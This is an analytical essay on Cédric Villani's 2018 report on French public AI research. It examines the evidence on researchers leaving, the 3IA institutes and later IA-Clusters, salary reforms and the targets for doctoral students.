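# Cédric Villani's 2018 proposals for French AI research: institutes, talent and computing

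## The report and its diagnosis of why researchers were leaving

Prime Minister Édouard Philippe commissioned the policy report *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (2018) from Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. Villani led the work from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018, and President Emmanuel Macron announced France's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) three weeks later. The report covers data and industrial policy, research, employment, ecology, ethics and inclusion. In its second part, about twenty pages on public research, Villani argued that French laboratories were losing their AI specialists and proposed a network of new institutes, higher pay, more doctoral students, less paperwork and a supercomputer.

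Villani's full-time team had six listed members. Only one, Marc Schoenauer, came from a research body. He was a senior researcher at Inria, the national institute for computer science. The others came from the French Digital Council, which advises the government, and from the defence procurement agency. The case for giving public research more money therefore came partly from someone who worked in public research, which is a reason to check it. The mission travelled to Palo Alto, Beijing, London and Tel Aviv, among other places. It held more than 300 hearings, according to the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018), a press pack from that November.

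French public researchers work for universities, graduate schools (*grandes écoles*) and national research bodies with their own laboratories. The CNRS, the national centre for scientific research, leans towards fundamental science. Inria covers computer science from theory to industrial use. The CEA, the atomic energy commission, began with nuclear work and has since moved into digital technology. Researchers at these bodies, like university lecturers, usually hold posts for life, mostly in the civil service. Villani calls this status one of the last advantages France has over its competitors, and often its only way to counter the salaries they offer. But the pay was low. After eight years of higher education, a researcher starting out in 2018 earned about 1.7 times the minimum wage.

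### Villani's account of the drain

France had trained good AI researchers for decades. In the 1980s Japan's economy ministry chose the French programming language Prolog for its Fifth Generation computing project. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known figures in deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), is French. But he had lived in the United States for years, and by 2018 he split his week between New York University and Facebook.

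French researchers had long been leaving for foreign universities, which paid more and offered better working conditions. Villani describes this as endemic. By 2018 large technology companies were hiring them too, and researchers no longer had to move to take the job. Facebook was enlarging the Paris branch of its laboratory, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), and Google was about to open a centre in the city. Villani says in the report's introduction that scientists were leaving the public sector this way every week.

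In a university, the person who leaves is usually a teacher as well. Villani calls French capacity to train master's and doctoral students "critical": courses were turning away bright applicants because the lecture theatres were full, just as employers wanted more graduates. Private courses had sprung up to meet the demand, but their quality varied and they had no contact with research, which matters in a field that changes so fast. One of the examples is weak. Villani mentions that Stéphane Mallat's lectures at the Collège de France were packed, but the Collège gives free public lectures and awards no degrees, so a full room there is a sign of interest more than of a teacher shortage. The general mechanism is plausible all the same. Fewer researchers means fewer teachers and then fewer graduates, and scarcity pushes up the salaries that drew the researchers away to begin with. (Villani leaves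 that last step implicit.)

Two further weaknesses have less to do with researchers leaving, but they explain Villani's remedy. French laboratories were poor at passing their results to industry, and company founders often went abroad, mostly to the United States, where they found funding and quicker decisions. Researchers also kept to their own disciplines. Villani argues that even gifted mathematicians and doctors will not produce good medical AI until each group has learnt something of the other's subject, and that joint seminars are not enough for this. He suspects that the scattering of expertise across so many institutions is to blame, but he poses this as a question and offers no evidence.

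### Are public researchers freer?

Villani argues that scientists in the big companies' best laboratories have real freedom, though how much depends on the employer, and that public researchers have less freedom than people think, because they must raise the money for their own projects. He therefore rejects the usual defence of a public research career, that its freedom makes up for bad pay.

Researchers seek funding through competitive calls, where most proposals fail. About 12% succeeded in the 2016 and 2017 calls of the ANR, the national research agency, and under 5% in FET, a European Union scheme for unconventional early-stage research. At these rates, an average team writes about eight proposals for each one the ANR funds and more than twenty for each one FET funds. Researchers also spend time reviewing other people's proposals and doing paperwork for hiring and purchasing. Those who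 give up on the calls often turn to industry for money and work on whatever topics companies want.

The half of this argument about public laboratories is convincing, although Villani gives no separate success rate for AI proposals, which may have done better or worse than the rest. He gives no evidence for the half about companies. A company can also withdraw the freedom it grants when its plans change, and a permanent post protects researchers against that. Villani does establish the narrower point that formal freedom is worth less when a researcher has to spend months each year applying for the resources to use it.

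### Counting the departures

The report's chapter on researchers leaving gives figures on skill shortages, but none that count departures from French laboratories. The consultancy McKinsey had warned in 2011 of a shortage of 190,000 data scientists by 2018. A 2017 study by IBM and two partners predicted 28% more data science and analyst jobs within five years. The Chinese company Tencent estimated that the world had 300,000 AI researchers and practitioners, against a demand in the millions, though Villani concedes that Tencent gave little detail on how it reached these figures.

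In *Does training in AI affect PhD students' careers?*, Boutros, Diodati and colleagues (2025) have since provided better evidence by following 35,492 people who took a French PhD in science, engineering or medicine between 2010 and 2018. They classed a thesis as AI if it contained at least one term from a list of AI keywords, which gave them 2,555 AI graduates, or 7.2%. They then searched for each person's publications and patents from two to six years after the thesis defence. They counted anyone with at least one paper or patent as having a research career, and used the affiliations on those records to identify where the person worked.

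By this measure, 1,159 of the AI graduates (45%) stayed in research. Boutros and colleagues matched them with an equal number of graduates who had not written an AI thesis but were similar in discipline, year, university and kind of supervisor.

| Affiliations two to six years after the PhD | AI thesis | Matched group without AI |
|---|---|---|
| At least one outside France | 49% | 47% |
| At least one in the United States or China | 15% | 12% |
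| At least one with a private organisation | 18% | 20% |
| Private organisations only | 9% | 9% |

About half of the AI graduates who stayed in research had a foreign affiliation at some point. This fits the old drain to foreign universities, but the matched group went abroad nearly as often, so AI had little to do with it. The only statistically significant gap, for the United States and China, was three percentage points (p = 0.03). In computer science, AI graduates were if anything less likely to work only for companies (8% against 11%). Boutros and colleagues see no brain drain from public to private research.

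That conclusion is less of a problem for Villani than it sounds. The study follows new graduates, while Villani was also worried about existing staff. A foreign affiliation may be a two-year postdoctoral contract, or a foreign student going home. The study also stops tracking 2010 graduates in 2016, when Facebook's Paris laboratory was about a year old. Its method misses some people who stay in research. Boutros and colleagues checked 100 careers by hand and found that ten of the 50 people classed as having left research were still in it. Employees of companies that publish little would be misclassified in the same way, so 9% is probably too low. Boutros and colleagues also mention a flow of graduates from France to private jobs in the United States and China, though the correlation they cite for it is weak (0.18). The ANR-supported AI-Edu project covers graduates up to 2022 and should capture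 more of the boom.

American laboratories do not seem to rely heavily on Europeans. Fortune (2025) reports that 85% of the foreign nationals in technical AI jobs at leading US labs come from China or India, which leaves 15% for all other countries. Even a small part of that 15% could hurt French research if it included the people who would have led French teams.

Data from online career profiles cover more recent years, but they are confusing. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) compares snapshots of the world's AI workforce from April 2024 and September 2025, the later one covering about 1.6 million people. Interface, a Berlin think tank, used a language model to sort the profiles by how closely each person works with AI. France dropped sharply in its national ranking. *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out*, a Science|Business news article on the same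 data, reports that France lost 45% of its AI researchers and engineers, while Germany gained 65%, the Netherlands 87% and Italy 117%.

It is hard to believe that nearly half of France's specialists left in a year and a half while Italy more than doubled its own. The language model classified 80% of profiles correctly on a test set of 100, and a small change in how it sorts people, or in how they describe their jobs, could change these totals a great deal. Science|Business warns that the method may explain some of the swings. Central News Agency's *Paris Becomes European AI Talent Hub, High Demand in Defense and Aerospace* (2026) describes another study, in which LinkedIn found that Paris's AI job market outperformed those of other European cities. A strong job market does not necessarily mean there are many researchers, but it is hard to reconcile with a 45% loss.

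Interface has stronger figures, but they suggest that France is attracting fewer foreigners, which is not the problem Villani described. Provisional government data show that France issued 7.9% fewer long-term talent visas in 2025, and 15.9% fewer to salaried workers. The share of AI professionals in France who were educated there rose, while the shares educated in India and China fell. France still gained more technology workers from the United States, on net, than any other European country.

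Headcounts don't settle the matter either. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research claimed more than 5,000 AI researchers in 2018. The Court of Auditors (Cour des comptes), the state audit body, reported more than 4,000 in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The two figures should not be compared to infer that a fifth of the researchers had left, because neither comes with a definition of who counts as an AI researcher. The auditors also present theirs as good news, the third-highest total in the world.

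Together, the measurements support the claim that many French-trained researchers go abroad, but cast doubt on the idea that AI made this much worse, at least among people who graduated before 2019. They provide almost no evidence about permanent staff leaving for companies, the claim that gave the chapter its urgency. The Cour des comptes reports that recruitment was still difficult in 2025 and that private-sector pay was a serious obstacle to academic careers, which supports Villani's explanation but doesn't quantify the losses.

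### Foreign laboratories in Paris

Villani saw the opening of Facebook and Google laboratories in Paris as a tribute to French science, but also worried that it could leave the public sector short of people. The government saw it mostly as a tribute. In its 2018 press pack, the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research lists Cisco, DeepMind, Facebook, Fujitsu, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Samsung and others as having opened or enlarged laboratories in France that year alone, and treats the list as proof of how good French researchers are.

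The best figures supporting an optimistic view of FAIR, Facebook's AI laboratory in Paris, come from the consultancy Asterès. *Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers* uses LinkedIn and ResearchGate pages to trace 123 researchers and doctoral students who have passed through the laboratory since 2015. It found that 93% of the laboratory's alumni were still in France. Of the 42 doctoral students who had finished their theses by the end of 2024, 62% had left Facebook's parent company, Meta. Nine alumni went to Mistral AI, the French developer of large language models, six to Google DeepMind's Paris office and three to Kyutai, another Paris laboratory. Some joined public research. Asterès does not claim that time at FAIR caused any of this, and people who chose a job in Paris may already have wanted to live there.

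More importantly, the 93% figure measures something different from what Villani was asking about. Someone who leaves Inria for Facebook's Paris laboratory and then joins Mistral has stayed in France but is still lost to public research and the students there.

Mistral's founders are examples of the gifted young graduates whom Villani feared the universities would never get. Arthur Mensch took a doctorate at Inria and later worked for DeepMind in Paris. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix did their doctoral research at FAIR in Paris, in partnership with French institutions, and stayed on there. The three started Mistral in 2023, which gave France a leading AI company, but none of them went into university teaching. None had given up a permanent public post to join a foreign company, so they would not appear in any count of staff leaving state laboratories.

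LeCun, the most famous name in Villani's chapter, made a similar move at the end of 2025, when he left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company with its headquarters in Paris. He has brought work back to France, but to a private firm, so the move is good for the French economy and does little for the shortage of teachers.

### From the report to a strategy

Macron presented the strategy at the Collège de France on 29 March 2018 and promised €1.5 billion of public money over the five-year presidential term. According to the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's summary of the speech, research was central to the strategy. Macron announced a network of institutes in four or five places, individual funding to attract the best researchers from around the world, and a rule change that would let public researchers spend half their time on a private project, up from 20%.

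The state committed less money than the speech had promised. The Cour des comptes found that it programmed €1,527 million for the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, and committed €1,272 million. These sums are approximate, because the ministries had great trouble reconstructing their own spending. Research received €588 million, more than the €445 million planned. Higher education other than doctorates received none of its planned €128 million, although the shortage of teaching was a large part of Villani's complaint. For the second phase, from 2023 to 2025, the state programmed about €1.1 billion, a third less than it had first announced.

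The auditors also checked all of the 2018 report's recommendations, which covered research, jobs, ecology and ethics. In 2025, about a third of them had still largely not been carried out.

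## Setting up the interdisciplinary AI institutes

Villani's main proposal was a national network of four to six Interdisciplinary Institutes for Artificial Intelligence, or 3IA institutes. The state confirmed four of them thirteen months after the report came out, but funded them for four years instead of the seven or more Villani had asked for. The shorter funding period caused some of their later troubles.

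### What Villani asked for

Each institute would do research, teach and work with companies. It would also specialise in a few subjects outside computing, such as health, law or ecology, in which its region already had willing teams. Villani wanted some institutes to study less fashionable branches of AI than deep learning, such as knowledge representation and game theory. He argued that these might lead to the next breakthrough and that the big technology companies seemed to be neglecting them.

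Canada offered a precedent. By Villani's figures, its federal government had set aside 125 million Canadian dollars (about €80 million) for AI research and talent, with 40 million for Montreal, 40 million for Toronto and 25 million for Edmonton. (Those shares add up to only 105 million, and Villani does not account for the rest.)

The institutes would have four kinds of researcher:

- Fellows would work there full time, on secondment from the civil service or under a direct contract, with a budget for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.
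- Associate fellows would keep a permanent post elsewhere and work part time at the institute, which would top up their salary and pay for a small team.
- Affiliated researchers would hold permanent posts in related subjects. The fellows would co-opt them, and they would have to attend seminars regularly.
- Visiting researchers would come for three months to a year, possibly spread over several years.

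Researchers recruited by the institutes would teach one or two modules a year. This light load would only modestly ease the shortage of teachers Villani had described.

Companies could choose from three kinds of membership. Permanent members would pay an annual fee, which the institute could scale to their means, and could station engineers on site. Affiliated members would pay less and attend seminars. Occasional members would buy advice by the hour. Villani points to a similar programme at the Technion, an Israeli university. He also wanted standard contracts, so that an institute and a company could agree terms, including who owns the results, in about a week.

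An independent international jury would choose the institutes in two stages, a short application and then a full one, to spare everyone unnecessary work. The state would cover basic running costs and match what companies paid. Villani wanted the funding to last at least seven years so that researchers would not soon be applying for grants again.

### A shorter grant

The ANR opened its call for candidates in July 2018. The text of the call, *Instituts interdisciplinaires d'intelligence artificielle* (2018), kept most of Villani's design but changed the funding.

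| | Villani's proposal | ANR call |
|---|---|---|
| Number of institutes | 4 to 6 | 4 or 5 |
| First funding period | At least 7 years | 4 years |
| State programme's share | Basic grant, plus matching of private money | At most a third of the budget |
| Companies' share | No fixed share | 20% on application, at least a third within 3 years |
| Size | No fixed size | 100 to 200 staff, €10–20 million a year |
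| Location | Existing premises if possible | Teams together on one campus |
| Selection | Independent international jury | International jury advises, Prime Minister decides |

The call set aside €100 million up to 2022, or €6.25 million a year for each of four institutes over four years. With the planned contributions from companies and public partners, each institute would have had €18.75 million a year, near the top of the ANR's range. The state then offered less. According to the French government's *Lancement de 4 Instituts Interdisciplinaires d'Intelligence Artificielle (3IA)* (2019), the state would contribute at least €75 million, and partners would bring the total to at least €225 million. That is about €4.7 million of state money a year for each institute, or €14.1 million including the partners' contributions.

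The new money came to less than even €14.1 million. Public partners could provide their third by lending equipment or assigning staff to the institute's projects, and those staff stayed on their original employer's payroll. Part of the budget was therefore salaries that the state was already paying.

The four-year term also undermined one of Villani's ideas for retaining fellows. He had suggested that the host institutions could give some of them permanent posts after at least five productive years, but the initial grant would run out before anyone qualified. The ANR did act on his point about contracts, requiring each institute to name a single negotiator for intellectual property and to have model agreements ready before it opened.

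### Why Paris-Saclay lost

Candidates had about nine weeks over the summer to submit a file of at most ten pages, plus CVs. Aude Billard of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne chaired the jury. None of its thirteen members worked for a French institution, and they included Stuart Russell and Michael Jordan of Berkeley and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. In November the state shortlisted Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse. The jury then examined their full proposals, and in April 2019 the state confirmed all four.

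Université Paris-Saclay was among the unsuccessful bidders, which was odd because Villani had said that its DATAIA institute, which the state already supported under another scheme, met nearly all the conditions for a 3IA institute.

The Cour des comptes blames the selection method, arguing that the jury looked more at the merits of each project than at the strength of the institution behind it, whereas a private investment fund would have examined the institution. AI moves fast and the institutes were slow to start, so their chosen topics risked being out of date by the time work began. A large university with many good researchers can switch topics when that happens.

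This criticism is only partly fair. The ANR told the jury to consider the number of top-level researchers at each site and their publications, which are qualities of an institution. Geography may also have counted. Villani had wanted the first stage of selection to spread the institutes around the country, and PRAIRIE, the winning project in central Paris, already gave the capital region one.

### A few sites or many?

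When the French government announced the winners, Guillaume Boudy, of the state's investment secretariat, argued for concentrating the money. He said it would strengthen the sites that the jury had found most advanced and most visible, and that French AI research would then organise itself around them. The argument has some force given how scattered Villani said French expertise was, because a foreign researcher thinking of moving to France, or a company with a problem to solve, can find one large institute more easily than thirty small teams.

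On the other hand, nobody knows in advance which research will matter. In late 2021 the state began to design a separate €73 million AI research programme and consulted scientists widely. The Cour des comptes notes that generative AI did not emerge as a priority from that consultation. ChatGPT appeared about a year later. This uncertainty is a reason to fund many topics, which does not in itself require many institutes. But when each institute has an official speciality, having few institutes makes it harder to support many topics.

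Concentrating research in a few institutes also leaves out good researchers in other cities. The state tried to make up for this with two calls, worth about €20 million each, for AI researchers outside the institutes. One paid for doctoral programmes. The other paid for chairs, which give a named researcher and a small team fixed-term funding. Forty-three chairs began in 2020, and most went to groups that were already organising themselves without the 3IA label, including DATAIA.

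The policy also funded AI research outside the four institutes. In November 2018 the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research planned to spend €100 million on the institutes by 2022 and another €100 million on AI projects through the ANR's ordinary calls. Those calls were open to everyone, but Villani had criticized them.

### What the four institutes did

The institutes signed their funding agreements in the summer of 2020, and the Cour des comptes dates their real start to 2021, although Paris and Toulouse had already held a joint robotics workshop in October 2019. They set up 150 chairs: 48 in Paris, 47 in Nice, 31 in Grenoble and 24 in Toulouse. Only 8% of the chairs, or about twelve, were international, which is few for a scheme that Villani had designed partly to attract researchers from abroad.

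Inria estimates that in four years the network brought together more than 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and trained more than 13,000 people a year. Inria has a stake in these results because it coordinated the network, was a partner in three of the institutes, and is listed by the CNRS as the original host of the one in Paris.

The ANR had required each institute to plan for at least twice as many students. *Premier bilan du réseau des 3IA* (Université Côte d'Azur, 2021), a joint press pack the four institutes published in December 2021, reported that Grenoble had already passed its 2022 target of 1,400 AI graduates a year, up from 700 in 2018. Toulouse had about 3,400 students learning AI, a rise of 70% in two years, and Nice reported a rise of 33%. But Grenoble reached its target partly by redesigning existing courses, so some of its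 700 extra graduates may be people who would have taken much the same degree anyway, with less AI in it. The added AI training is useful to employers, but the increase does not necessarily mean that Grenoble opened 700 new places.

Grenoble also had more than 70 private partners and more than 100 joint projects. Claude Le Pape-Gardeux of Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, says in the press pack that discussions at the institute persuaded the company to begin long-term research with the university, including work on software that partly automates the reading of technical standards and regulations. Villani had hoped for this kind of contact, but a press pack would not feature disappointed partners.

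### From four institutes to nine clusters

In November 2021 the government announced a second phase of the AI strategy, in which "IA-Clusters" would replace the 3IA institutes. The ANR did not publish the call until June 2023, when the first four-year grants were close to ending. That year the member of parliament Philippe Pradal questioned the research minister about the future of the Nice institute (Pradal, in *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*). The state had to provide bridging money to keep the institutes running.

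According to *IA Cluster*, the ANR's own account of the selection, the four existing institutes went straight to full proposals. Other sites sent 16 letters of intent. Eight of these led to full proposals, and the evaluation committee rejected three. Stuart Russell co-chaired the committee with Antoine Bordes of Helsing, a defence technology company. Nine of its 16 members worked in France, several of them for companies, so it was less of an outside body than the 2019 jury. One member worked for Thales, which co-funds two of the winning clusters. The ANR's rules barred anyone with a conflict of interest from seeing the file or joining the discussion.

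Late in the evaluation, the state cut the budget to €360 million and the term from seven years to five, then asked the candidates for further documents. The budget had been €450 million according to the Cour des comptes and €500 million according to the ANR. By the Cour's figure, the total fell by 20%, but the annual amount rose from €64 million (450 ÷ 7) to €72 million (360 ÷ 5). By the ANR's figure, the annual amount hardly changed. The clusters lost two years of security, which was what Villani had most wanted for the institutes.

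AEF info's *Clusters IA* (2024) reports that President Macron announced the nine winners on 21 May 2024. The Prime Minister signed the decision on 4 November, three years after the first announcement. By the end of June 2025 the state had paid out €61 million, or 17% of the total. The Cour des comptes attributes such delays partly to careful checking of the projects and partly to complicated governance and a habit of waiting for political confirmation at annual events such as the VivaTech technology fair.

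| Cluster | Lead institution | State grant | Private co-funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR[AI]RIE-PSAI* | Université Paris Sciences et Lettres | €75m | 33% |
| MIAI* | Université Grenoble Alpes | €70m | 36% |
| Hi! PARIS | Institut Polytechnique de Paris, HEC Paris | €70m | 43% |
| PostGenAI@Paris | Sorbonne Université | €35m | 42% |
| ENACT | Universities of Lorraine and Strasbourg | €30m | 48% |
| DATAIA | Université Paris-Saclay | €20m | 220% |
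| ANITI* | Université de Toulouse | €20m | 20% |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur* | Université Côte d'Azur | €20m | 222% |
| SequoIA | Université de Rennes | €20m | 45% |

\* Former 3IA institute.

There are more centres now, but the money is still concentrated. The three largest grants make up 60% of the total, and the four clusters in the Paris region share 56%. PRAIRIE received the largest grant, worth €15 million a year. According to News Tank's *IA Cluster de Paris à Nice les premiers projets lauréats détaillés* (2024), it planned to open a Paris School of AI in September 2025. Nice and Toulouse get €4 million a year each, slightly less than the average 3IA institute received in the first phase, so for them the new programme is mostly a continuation of the old one.

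The call required private co-funding of at least 20%, and the Cour des comptes sees the results as a sign of real demand from companies. The percentages must be relative to the state grant, since two of them exceed 100. On that basis, Nice and Paris-Saclay each expect about €44 million from companies, against about €25 million for PRAIRIE, whose grant is nearly four times as large. Toulouse only just reaches the minimum, even with Airbus among its partners. These figures come from the clusters' financing plans, so they show how much funding was promised rather than how much was received.

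### Temporary staff for permanent courses

The new label solved some problems. The Cour des comptes had complained in 2023 that the respective roles of the 3IA institutes and the other centres were unclear. All nine now have the same status, a university in charge and clearer specialities.

The auditors mainly object that the grants pay mostly for temporary contracts and hourly teaching, with no guarantee that the jobs will last. This matters less for research, where doctoral and postdoctoral positions are temporary anyway, than for degree courses, which need lecturers every year. A university that hires lecturers on a five-year grant has to find other money when the grant ends.

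This is more pressing because the clusters aim to raise the number of people completing AI courses from 39,200 in 2023 to 101,600 a year by 2030. Bachelor's degrees account for the largest part of the increase, rising from 9,000 to 34,000. The five-year grants that the Prime Minister signed in late 2024 will expire at about the time the clusters are supposed to reach full size.

Universities could move permanent posts into AI from other subjects, but the Cour des comptes points out that only a large and well-run university can do this easily. To address this, the state designed AI Faculty France, a €40 million programme that would fund chairs only where a university created permanent posts. It announced the programme in May 2024, had committed none of the money by June 2025, and then moved the programme to the strategy's third phase.

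The ANR's evaluation plan schedules the first measurement of the clusters' results for 2026. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the government from July, the member of parliament Antoine Valentin (2026) cites a further €655 million for AI that ministers had announced in June, but he does not say whether the clusters will get any of it. He also complains that the post of national AI coordinator was vacant from July 2025 to March 2026, while the clusters were still starting up.

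### A European laboratory?

Villani meant the French network to become part of a European one. He left the form of the European network open but suggested as a model the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which European states fund together and which has operated since 1974. France would begin building the network with Germany. Villani also mentioned existing plans for an intergovernmental AI institute, which would leave intellectual property to its industrial partners as long as they were clearly European.

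Cooperation since then has mostly been through agreements and networks. Inria signed a framework agreement with the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in January 2020, and France and Germany ran joint calls for projects. PRAIRIE coordinates the Paris-region branch of ELLIS, a European network for machine learning. French laboratories also joined European Union networks on subjects such as trustworthy AI.

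These arrangements connect researchers who stay with their own employers, whereas the molecular biology laboratory hires its own scientists and provides their laboratories. That costs far more and requires governments to agree on where to put the buildings. Connecting existing researchers is easier, but France has had trouble with that too. The Cour des comptes found that France struggled to connect its national strategy with the European one on anything beyond funding, which hindered long-term planning.

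## Recruiting and keeping researchers: pay, doctoral places and paperwork

Villani wanted the state to at least double starting salaries in public research. From 2021, the state raised new recruits' minimum salary by about 18%. It also let researchers spend more of their week in companies and paid for several hundred more doctoral students. It made less progress on paperwork, and France recruited fewer foreign researchers than it had hoped.

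### Starting salaries

Villani thought it unrealistic to match big technology companies' pay. He wanted researchers to earn enough to live in the Paris region, and the gap with company pay to be small enough not to drive away graduates who wanted a public career. He argued that pay of about 1.7 times the minimum wage was already driving them away. The French minimum wage in 2018 was about €1,500 a month before deductions, so doubling researchers' pay meant raising it from roughly €2,550 to €5,100 a month.

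Villani's chapter on research gives no figures for company salaries and no evidence of what pay it would take to keep a graduate. His call to double pay therefore rests on a judgement that existing pay was far too low, and it is hard to say whether €5,100 would have been enough.

Villani also counted on permanent posts to attract and keep researchers, since they allow people to plan long projects. But senior researchers who join the French system late have to buy back many years of pension contributions, and Villani wanted the state to help with the cost. He wanted similar help for researchers moving within France, since otherwise those who had left the country and returned would be better off than those who had stayed. It is unclear whether the state ever helped with pensions.

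The pay rise came with the research programming law of December 2020, which plans public research budgets up to 2030. While the bill was still before Parliament, the research ministry promised that from 2021 no young researcher would start on less than twice the minimum wage (Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche, 2020). The ministry's later summary lists €26 million for young researchers' careers from 2021 and €2.5 billion over seven years for bonuses for research staff in general (Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche, 2021).

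Raising starting pay from 1.7 to 2 times the minimum wage is an increase of about 18%, and anyone who would have started on slightly more than 1.7 times gained less. The rise also applied to every discipline, so it did not make AI posts more attractive than posts in other fields.

Better pay only helps people who can get a post. A member of the Assemblée nationale pointed out in a written question that the state had created 376 full-time jobs under the law in 2021, out of 700 planned. Universities could do little to make up the difference. Amue (2020), an agency that provides shared services to universities, notes that the ten-year plan does not cover their general funding, which Parliament still sets each year.

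The *Loi n° 2020-1674 du 24 décembre 2020 de programmation de la recherche* (Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche, 2020) did open a faster route to a senior post. It lets institutions hire someone with a doctorate on a contract of three to six years and then, if a committee approves, make them a permanent professor or research director. The institution must show that it needs the post for its scientific strategy or international appeal, which an AI department could easily do. In most cases, these contracts can make up at most 15% of a year's recruitment of professors, or 20% for research directors.

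The scheme could suit a researcher in their thirties who has offers from abroad and does not want to start again on a junior grade, but it requires a trial period before the permanent post. The member of parliament's question also cites a report which found that some institutions used the scheme more than others, and that its recruits had no guarantee of academic freedom.

### Half a week in a company

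To bring researchers' pay closer to market salaries, Villani proposed that permanent staff be allowed to spend up to half their time in industry at company rates, which meant abolishing a rule against doubling their pay. A lecturer would have to find a replacement, such as an experienced postdoctoral researcher. If the company covered the cost and someone competent took the classes, the university could not refuse the arrangement. Time spent in a company would also count towards promotion and a pension.

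The Allègre law of 1999 already let researchers work with companies, for example by founding one or by giving scientific help to one that used their results. The government told the Assemblée nationale in a written reply that its PACTE bill loosened the conditions. The bill, which became law in 2019, carried out Macron's promise to let researchers spend half their time on a private project. Researchers who wanted to help found a company would need only their employer's agreement, without going before an ethics commission first. According to slides by the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche, researchers could also now own up to 32% of a company's capital, up from 20%, and those who had left to start a company could accept a promotion without first returning to their old post.

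The arrangement costs the state almost nothing, but the university loses half the time of a specialist it already has trouble replacing. Villani answers that postdoctoral researchers can take over the classes, which works for an introductory course but less well for supervising theses. The rule makes sense for researchers who would otherwise have resigned, because the university keeps half their time, but it worsens the teaching shortage when applied to those who would have stayed full time.

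In its 2025 audit, the Cour des comptes still recommended that the state encourage movement in both directions between public research and companies, so the auditors evidently did not think the 2019 law had solved the problem.

### Should AI researchers earn more than others?

A new historian and a new AI researcher have studied for about the same time and do similar jobs. Paying the AI researcher twice as much looks unfair, and common pay scales exist largely to prevent such gaps. Special treatment for AI would also give other researchers a reason to describe their work as AI.

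The reply is that companies compete much more for AI researchers than for historians. If universities pay both the same, history departments fill their posts but computer science departments do not, which leaves fewer people to teach students who want to learn AI. Villani added that productivity among AI researchers varies "by several orders of magnitude", but he gave no evidence for this. Even if he was right, that would justify paying some AI researchers more than others, not necessarily paying them all more than historians.

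Villani mostly avoided the objection by not limiting his proposals to AI. He asked for higher starting salaries for researchers and professors in general, and said that his measures on pensions and on work in industry could apply to any field. That is fairer but far more expensive. Doubling the pay of a hundred new AI recruits would cost about €3 million a year before employer contributions (100 × €2,550 × 12), which is small next to a strategy of €1.5 billion, so cost becomes a serious obstacle only if every discipline gets the same increase.

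The state gave everyone a small rise and paid a few people more through chairs. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research had planned 40 chairs outside the 3IA institutes, modelled on "Make Our Planet Great Again", President Macron's scheme for recruiting climate scientists. The 43 that began in 2020 each received roughly €465,000 from the state for the holder and the team. Universities, companies and local authorities added funding, and the defence ministry's innovation agency co-financed four.

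A chair avoids the fairness objection because the holder has won an open competition, and it leaves the pay scale unchanged. But it lasts only a few years, so it competes poorly with a permanent job offer from Google.

In 2024 the AI Commission, a group of experts advising the government, proposed going further with an "AI exception" that would relax the rules on pay and paperwork for public AI researchers. The state does not seem to have adopted it. In November 2025 the Cour des comptes was still asking for a special mission to study how to make AI research careers more attractive, and added that a measure not confined to AI might also be desirable.

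A pay supplement for any post that a university has repeatedly failed to fill might satisfy both sides. It would go mostly to AI posts at first because they are hard to fill, but other subjects could claim it if companies started hiring their staff too.

### Did France double its AI doctoral students?

Villani asked for a drastic increase in the number of master's and doctoral students in AI but set no figure. In the government's plan of November 2018, the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research promised to double the number of doctoral students supported each year, from 250 to 500.

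Villani and the government also differed on how to award doctoral grants. Villani argued that professors are more likely to stay if they can lead a research group, which requires recruiting students quickly. He wanted every doctoral school to have grants reserved for AI, which it would award after consulting a local committee. The government chose a yearly national call, the kind of competition Villani blamed for wasting researchers' time. The state paid half of each grant, and the host laboratory or a company paid the rest.

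"Supported each year" could mean all the students being funded at a given time, or only the new ones. The second reading fits the ministry's figures better. Students in France had defended 1,054 AI theses over the previous four years, or about 264 a year, close to the starting figure of 250. On this reading, doubling required about 250 additional students a year, or 1,000 over four years.

The plan did not contain enough places to double the number of doctoral students. The ministry expected more than 300 students from the national call and more than 300 from the 3IA institutes, or a little over 600 in total. It said only that the call would "contribute" to the doubling and did not explain where the other students would come from.

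The Cour des comptes gives these results for the first phase:

| Source of places | Number | Problem with the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral contracts | About 300 | Some may be in the institutes too |
| Theses done in companies | About 100 | Some may be among the 300 contracts |
| 3IA institutes | Nearly 500 | Includes postdoctoral researchers |
| Total | At most about 900 | |

Even with no double counting, 900 people over four years is 225 a year, short of the 250 needed. If half of the 500 people in the institutes were postdoctoral researchers, the total would drop to 650, or about 160 a year. Some of the company theses would probably have gone ahead without the strategy.

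The table may also leave people out, because holders of the 43 chairs and teams with ordinary ANR grants could hire doctoral students too. The national call seems to have delivered roughly the 300 places planned for it. The state therefore probably did most of what it had budgeted for, but the evidence does not show that it doubled the number of students.

Better records would have settled this, but the Cour des comptes found in its 2023 audit that the state had gradually stopped tracking its indicators for the strategy. The state did not agree on new indicators until 2024.

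A shortage of candidates may have been another limit. In 2016 France had 18 specialised AI master's degrees, with 672 students in their final year. Filling 500 doctoral places would have taken three-quarters of those students, when companies also wanted to hire them. But by 2018 there were 35 such degrees, counting those with AI as a major, and doctoral students can also come from engineering schools, other master's courses or abroad.

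Later measures have added more doctoral places. The €73 million research programme that the state designed in 2021 has recruited 150 doctoral students. The 2020 law also lets companies employ doctoral students on a special fixed-term contract, for three years at first and five at most. Duties other than research can take up at most a sixth of the student's working time.

The target for the nine IA-Clusters is to go from 2,200 people at doctoral level in 2023 to 3,600 in 2030, a rise of 64%. The 2023 figure is nearly nine times the 250 students of 2018, so the two cannot be on the same basis, and the difference between them does not measure growth. The clusters may be counting everyone enrolled for a doctorate, or using a much wider definition of AI.

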